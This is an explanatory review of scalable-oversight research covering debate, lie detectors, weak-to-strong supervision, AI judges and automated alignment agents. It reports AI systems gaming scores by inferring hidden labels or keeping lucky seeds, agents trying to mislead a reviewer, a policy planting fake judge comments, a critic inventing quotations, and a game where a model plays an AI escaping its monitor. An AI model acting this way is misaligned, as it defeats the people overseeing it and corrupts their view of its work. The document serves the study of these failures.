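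But that difference depends on how often the consultant is wrong. As an invented example, suppose judges are right 90% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 58% of the time when it defends the wrong one. If each happens half the time, their accuracy is 74%, as in Michael and colleagues' study. If the consultant is right 90% of the time and the judges' two rates stay the same, their accuracy is 87%, above the 84% for debate. So debate might do little for the accuracy of people whose assistant is already mostly reliable, though it would matter more if the assistant were trying to mislead them.

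Hiding the text from the judge is also an imperfect way to simulate judging a superhuman model. The judge lacks information, which a debater can supply by quoting the text. But quoting the crucial line of a mathematical proof may not help someone who can't follow the proof. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In their own experiment, raters could search the web, and seeing two opposing cases neither helped nor misled them. This was a weak test of debate, though, because neither side could reply to the other and raters may have ignored both.

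*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on public disputes instead of hidden stories. People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims after talking to one AI adviser or to two that disagreed. They were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with two advisers, and sceptics also moved towards the correct view. The judges' biases made the study closer to real human feedback, but other people had already settled the facts.

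### Lie detectors during labelling

Critics and debaters can help only by putting a flaw into words. A detector that reads a model's internal activity doesn't have this limitation, and developers could use it to decide which answers need a careful human check. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested such a method at FAR.AI:

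1. A simple classifier learns to separate truthful from deceptive answers by the internal activity they produce in the model.
2. During labelling, the classifier flags suspicious answers.
3. Flagged answers go to an expensive, trusted judge, and the rest go to a cheap judge that lies can fool.
4. The policy trains on the resulting preferences with RLHF.

The researchers used Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, 34% of the smallest model's answers were lies that the detector missed, compared with 14% for the largest. The researchers had not known in advance which way the trend would go, because larger models are easier for a detector to read but may also be better at exploiting a judge's mistakes. A similar trend appeared in another family of models with up to 32 billion parameters.

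One undetected lie in every seven answers is still a lot. The figures also show how much training can undermine a detector, since only the lies it misses can still earn a reward from the cheap judge.

The method saves money only if the detector rarely flags honest answers, because the trusted judge has to check every flagged answer. How often detectors flagged honest answers depended on their training data. When the researchers set the detectors to catch 90% of lies, one trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14%. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%.

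The experiment used a dataset that pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the conversation always contains enough information to expose the lie. The researchers expect that a system that only read the text would do better than their detector in this setting. A detector would be most valuable for lies that nobody can recognise from the text, but the labelled examples it needs are also hardest to collect for those lies.

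## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the model they supervise

Critics, debaters and lie detectors are meant to improve the judgements that a model trains on. But a capable model might also learn the right behaviour from partly wrong judgements, if it already understands the task better than its supervisor does. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by using a small model to supervise a large one.

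### A small model in place of people

Sandwiching can't show how well people would supervise a model better than every expert, because nobody could mark its work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved the whole problem down a level, to tasks whose answers they knew:

1. A small model trains on correct answers to a task. It then labels new examples and makes mistakes, as people would.
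2. A much larger model, with pretraining only, trains on those labels. This is the student.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its result is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to reach.

From these three results they calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

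If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is only as good as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling despite the faulty labels. The PGR doesn't depend on the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so a supervisor at 60%, a student at 61.5% and a ceiling of 62% also give 0.75.

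A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor's labels only have to bring out that knowledge. However, training rewards the student for matching the labels even when they are wrong, so it might learn to repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

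### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as questions of ethics or common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
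| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers |

On the language tasks, the researchers added a reward for the student's confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added reward slightly hurt performance when the student was small.

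In chess, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on. This resembles the plan of using each generation of assistants to oversee the next, and it worked much better than having the smallest model label puzzles directly for the largest. The same procedure helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

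The poor result on reward modelling matters most here, because human judgement enters RLHF through the reward model. If the weak reward model predicted people's choices 60% of the time and one trained on the choices themselves predicted them 75% of the time, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would reach only 61.5%.

Burns and colleagues improved on this by first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without telling it which ones people had preferred. That added 10 to 20 percentage points. They reached 30% to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a developer supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have. They concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

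The researchers couldn't explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. Disagreement among raters doesn't fully explain it, since that lowers the ceiling too. Perhaps pretraining better prepares a model to tell whether a film review is positive than to predict which of two chatbot answers a contractor would pick. The researchers also did not train a policy against the reward model, so even the 30% to 40% figure leaves out the damage that a policy could do by exploiting the remaining errors.

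More feedback from a weak supervisor can also make the student perform worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first but declined before it had seen every label once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited labels, it should copy the supervisor exactly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports a similar warning mathematically. It also proves that the student's errors depend on how accurate the supervisor is on new examples and how well the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy.

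### Where the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic.

Human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. Pretraining on human text teaches a model a lot about what people believe and where they go wrong, but nothing in particular about the mistakes of a weaker language model. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although all were trained to match the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor were a person, more capable students might instead copy more errors because they could predict the person's mistakes better, as Cotra expects of Alex.

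Future models may also know things that no human text contains. The student in these experiments had probably seen people answer similar questions during pretraining, so the labels only had to bring out what it had already learned. Knowledge that a model acquired through reinforcement learning may be harder to bring out. The researchers ran one small test of this, in which AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The newer model became much more accurate than AlexNet. This is encouraging, but classifying pictures is very different from judging plans that no person understands.

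Later methods rely less on the supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) replaces the weak label with the student's own answer wherever the student seems to know the answer. This did better on three language benchmarks than always using the weak labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model only on labels it generates itself, which an algorithm selects for coherence with one another. On tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and preferences between answers, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

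These results suggest that human labels are often a poor way to elicit a model's knowledge. People still need to check the outcome, because a set of answers can be coherent but false.

### Oversight as a contest

The students in these experiments had no reason to mislead their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied supervision as a contest between an overseer and an opponent with instructions to get past it. Language models played both roles in four games:

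- **Mafia.** Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret killer among the players.
- **Debate.** The overseer judges a debate of three rounds.
- **Backdoor Code.** The opponent hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its original tests but fail on an input that the opponent chose, and the overseer must notice something suspicious.
- **Wargames.** The opponent plays an AI system that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

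The researchers gave every model two Elo ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. On the chess scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating these two ratings to the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general ability.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the opponent more, but only because more of the stronger opponents' backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer.

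Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do, where each model, once overseen, oversees a stronger one. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step must succeed. Suppose overseers have a 300-point advantage in a game against opponents of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. An overseer whose opponent has 400 more points of general ability is then 100 points behind in the game and wins 36% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer is 100 points ahead at each of the two steps and wins each 64% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 41% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

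With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these chances of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Larger gaps between the supervisor and the model generally made success less likely.

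All four estimates depend on strong assumptions: that the fitted lines continue for models stronger than any tested, that success at one step does not affect the next, and that a model that has been through one round of oversight is trustworthy enough to carry out the next. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what users like rather than ability, and a model that plays at deception on request may behave differently from one with its own reasons to deceive. The backdoors were often obvious to people as well. The percentages are poor estimates of the risk from any real system. The more useful result is that greater ability can favour either side, and that researchers can measure which side it favours before they rely on a method.

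### Automating the search for better methods

Burns and colleagues had said that supervising superhuman models would take new techniques. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used AI agents to look for them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR of a small student model supervised by an even smaller one. The student had to predict preferences between chat answers. The 2023 study had recovered about 10% of the performance gap on a similar task, with different models and data. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

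Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of their simple ideas was to train the student first on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. This gave a PGR of 0.68. Giving each agent a different, vague starting direction helped a great deal, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas.

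The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit without limit and keep whatever happened to score well on the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how good their method is.

The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them:

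- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor altogether.
- On programming problems, agents ran the code against tests to find out whether it was correct.
- They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- They changed a single prediction, checked whether the score rose, and so worked out the hidden label.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents found new tricks in response to patches to the test environment, and only very strict limits on submissions stopped them.

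Transfer to new settings is a better test of whether the agents had found something general. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human result. Another leading method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. When the researchers tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried at that scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues blame the failure on the crude way they asked the model for its preferences, and say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

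The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and this took them far less time than coming up with the methods themselves would have. This fits Leike's claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but the researchers already knew from the PGR which methods were worth understanding.

### Repairing known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to train a small model out of one of ten bad behaviours, such as sycophancy, deception or giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five public benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed on each benchmark, so a method that made no progress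 on one of them scored zero. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without damaging general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the people earned $150.

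However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some had built training data to resemble the benchmarks, and eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The study reports no methods from these 39 attempts. But the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that another copy of itself used, and 2.4% is best treated as a minimum.

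These methods transferred better than those from April. All ten worked on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the automated audits.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta had collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. That contrast is weaker evidence about human feedback than it seems, because the early version had already had some training on good behaviour and the experiment covered only those ten behaviours. Sonnet 5 had also been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The two models were so close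 in ability that the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a far stronger one.

An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fairly describes the limits. Anthropic adds that nobody has tested whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

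### Tasks without a score

Both groups of agents worked on problems that a computer could mark, unlike what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", on which his team made little progress in 2025. Leike, who took part in the 2023 study and the April one, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he did not really know why. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct labels do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that help people or models reason about an answer make little difference. If he is right, the lack of progress may be due more to the available test tasks than to the methods, but nobody would have good tasks on which to show that the methods work.

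The later automated studies do not contradict him. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success. It hopes to move on to work whose success is harder to measure. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in many fields, developers could use those methods to train models to judge research that has no score. The uneven transfer to programming and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the agents have not found such methods yet.

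Slow experiments may be a problem even where a score exists. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and each test of a remedy would then take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if developers automated the fuzzy parts of alignment research anyway. It sets aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the work. Even honest agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then go ahead in the belief that they had found a way to align the next model, whereas they would know if the agents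 had simply failed to find one.

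## Experiments in which an AI judge supplies the reward

When a task has no automatic score and people cannot read all the work, a developer can have another AI system score it. To save money, developers first had AI judges score answers that paid raters could have judged. More recent experiments use an AI judge that is weaker than the model it scores, and test whether a critic can stop the model from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

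### Principles in place of raters

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without asking anyone which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them. In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. A model that RLHF has made helpful, but not harmless, receives a request meant to provoke a bad answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app.
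2. The model receives a principle, drawn at random, and criticises its answer. It writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the harm. It then repeats the criticism and the rewriting with newly drawn principles, until it has made four revisions.
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

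The second stage is RLHF with an AI system doing part of the raters' job:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each provocative request.
2. Another model reads both answers and a principle, for example to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probability it gives to each answer becomes the label.
3. A reward model trains on about 183,000 of these labels and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.
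4. The policy trains against this reward model.

People therefore still judged helpfulness. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples and some 42,000 of the provocative requests.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. It also explained its objections, whereas the older assistant often just refused to answer. But the two assistants had learned from different instructions. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier RLHF project, whose raters had rewarded evasive replies, whereas the researchers told crowdworkers in the new comparison to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. New human labels collected under that instruction might have narrowed the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a model can apply written principles well enough to train another model, but weaker evidence that it applies them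 better than people would.

Written principles are also much easier to change than a set of human labels. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases, such as telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. With human labels, they would have had to collect new comparisons.

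Another problem was that the labelling model usually became almost certain of its choice when it reasoned first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4. Training on these confident labels made the policy's answers more extreme, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%.

Many of the written criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced revisions that scored almost as well without writing any criticism first. So when a better answer follows a sensible criticism, a reader can't assume that the criticism caused the improvement.

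### AI labels compared with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels under equal conditions, which Anthropic had not done. They trained one policy on human comparisons and another on comparisons by PaLM 2, a Google language model, then asked people to judge the outputs of both.

| Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
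|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies to provocative requests rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. People who compared the two trained policies directly had no clear preference between them on summaries or helpful replies. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

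PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78% of pairs of summaries. Agreement among people was 73% to 77%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human rater was confident, while the figure for people covers the whole dataset. On helpfulness, the best agreement was 69%. The labelling model's choice could also depend on which answer came first, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

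A much smaller version of PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 63% of the summaries. Even so, people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large version's labels. Random mistakes in AI labels, like those in human labels, partly average out in training.

In another version, the small model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning instead of comparing answers. This removes the separate reward model and the need to keep it up to date. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the policy before this training, and people still preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve using its own judgement, at least on answers that people can assess.

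These results concern the supply of feedback and come from tasks that ordinary raters can judge. The final test again measured human preferences, so it would miss any error that neither people nor PaLM 2 detect. PaLM 2 is also an old model, and the newer AI rater in Jain and colleagues' study checked facts more accurately than a majority of human raters.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes AI feedback as cheaper than human feedback and, in some studies, at least as good. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say that human labels are still expensive and go out of date during training, while AI labels vary in quality and are vulnerable to reward hacking.

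An AI judge can also pass on its biases. When one model labels all the data, its mistakes recur throughout, whereas forty contractors share only some of theirs. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify these biases, and recommend trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that an AI judge was less accurate on some types of task, which left the reward model poor at telling whether answers were correct.

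### The work left to people

With an AI judge, people make fewer decisions, but each one matters more. One careless choice by a human rater spoils one comparison, whereas one badly worded principle out of 16 would affect about 11,000 of Anthropic's 183,000 AI labels. The researchers admit they chose these principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and think a wider group should write them in future.

People also write rubrics, which tell a judge what to look for. Elasky and colleagues note that efforts to make AI labels more reliable often bring human experts back to write rubrics and select data.

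When an AI judge supplies the reward, people still have to check the judge. In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens long, too long for anyone to assess quickly during training. They expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to reward the next, while people design the rules for judging, audit the results and revise the rules. Auditors need some cases where they know the right verdict, and those are scarce on the tasks where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Debate is meant to make the judge more reliable on the cases nobody audits.

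### Debate before a weaker AI judge

In earlier studies with human judges, debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge that has all the information but is less capable than the debaters. The nine tasks included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Both debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were models of equal or lesser ability.

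Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy on every task. But half of the consultants again had to defend the wrong answer, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test. When the article was hidden from the judge, it did better with a debate than alone, though not as well as a judge that could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate brought a small advantage or none.

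Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant then convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, its verdicts can't be used to decide which answers to reward. When the AI faced an opponent, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one. This suggests that debate would give a better training signal, although the researchers didn't train any debaters.

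### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In their version, a proposer solved a problem, and a critic decided for itself whether to agree. Both gave two short speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions that a proposer defended without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

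The researchers measured verdicts by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions it recognises. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is 41% because it recognises no incorrect solutions.

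The researchers also read transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Right verdicts the judge had checked, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
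| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more dependable figure. Debate therefore helped in three of the five pairings, by about 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions. This matters in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the policy to produce more like it, whereas rejecting a right one only wastes a good example.

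Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it offers a "usable advantage". The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less once it had a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead.

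This result qualifies Leike's argument that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, but debate helped in only three. A critic can be much better at checking than at solving and still have no information that would help the judge.

Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, and both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which part mattered more. The helpful pairings also used the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a rewritten account, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

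Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. In the three pairings that benefited, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Once the critic points to an input on which a program fails, a capable judge can test that claim, and further argument adds little. A second independent proposer defending the solution did not help in this way on the programming tasks, so the benefit didn't come merely from giving the judge more to read.

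These are measurements of labels on solutions that already exist. In training, the policy would adapt to the judge, and the critic would too.

### Training Alice, Bob and the judge

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics:

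1. The model, playing Alice, reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique. Its private reasoning is also hidden from the judge.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
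4. The model learns from both roles. The judge never changes.

After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. The critic exists to improve the reward and doesn't have to be honest, much as a lawyer argues one side of a case.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was rewarding a stronger one. In debate training, the researchers used the right answers only to measure progress. They compared debate with two other methods, training with the same judge but without Bob and training on the right answers.

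| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and verified answers, but that gap was less than five points. The comparison used three runs with the judge alone, four with debate, which adds a critic, and one with verified answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

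More importantly, without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. Without Bob, a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training, because the reward rises as the policy gets worse. They would reach the 72.6% only if they happened to stop at the right time, whereas with debate they could stop at many points and be close to 74.7%.

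Without a critic, Alice used crude tricks. She wrote comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. She also declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to repeat her steps instead of examining them. These tricks mostly disappeared when Bob was present, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem.

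Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics. When a judge supplied the reward, the policy earned nearly as much on new problems as on training problems, but it earned much less on new problems when the reward came from verified answers. The researchers suggest that a phrase that fools the judge on one problem probably fools it on many others, whereas a method of proof may work on only a few. If so, even a few exploitable problems in the training data could teach a policy to use such tricks everywhere.

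Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions, as human raters do in RLHF, sped up reward hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs with no limit on the length of his critiques, he wrote much longer ones, the judge favoured the longer text, and Bob won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Bob also had the advantage of reading Alice's solution first, so he could adapt his critique to it, while she had to prepare for anything he might write.

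If Bob, the critic, wins almost every time whatever Alice writes, right and wrong solutions earn nearly the same reward, and she has almost nothing to learn from. She can still learn when Bob wins often, as long as right solutions do clearly better than wrong ones. Suppose he persuades the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A right solution is then accepted 20% of the time and a wrong one 5%, so the reward still favors right solutions by four to one.

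The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for longer ones. Accuracy stayed stable under all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. In his critiques, he pointed out real errors but also complained about the wording of the problem and used bold type and capital letters. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he soon stopped because he received reward only when Alice lost.

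Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so the word limit can stop a critic from explaining them, and the judge then misses them. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. This is a serious reservation because debate is meant to prevent exploitation. It suggests that developers would have to rebalance the game for each new judge and kind of task, and that they would find an imbalance harder to notice when they have no right answers to check against.

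Persuading the judge of the truth was also difficult. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the right answers to decide Bob's reward. He became reasonably good at the task when he only had to say whether Alice was right, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too stubborn, or its votes too random to learn from. This matches the second half of Elasky and colleagues' condition, that a critic's knowledge is of little use if the judge can't or won't act on it.

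An extra round can partly make up for a weak judge. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice, on her own, quickly exploited this judge. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice answer him helped further, bringing accuracy close to the normal judge's with one critique. But the speeches were poor. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and she replied with capitals and accusations. With the normal judge, her reply brought no benefit, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found for labels.

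The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to remove than a goal a model has learned.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Other attempts to train debaters have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early success on reading comprehension questions, but the debaters had to defend assigned answers, and the judge couldn't see the text. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained a prover and an estimator, the two roles in the newer theory of debate, on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report a problem with the incentives.

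The closest comparison with DeepMind's study is work by Wells and colleagues from the same year, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, so the judge became less reliable during training. The calculation above shows that both results can hold at once, provided that right solutions still win more often than wrong ones.

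DeepMind's team attributes the difference to the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and its judge could already assess most solutions, so they had to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. The two studies agree more than their main results suggest, because DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge until the researchers limited the length of the critic's output.

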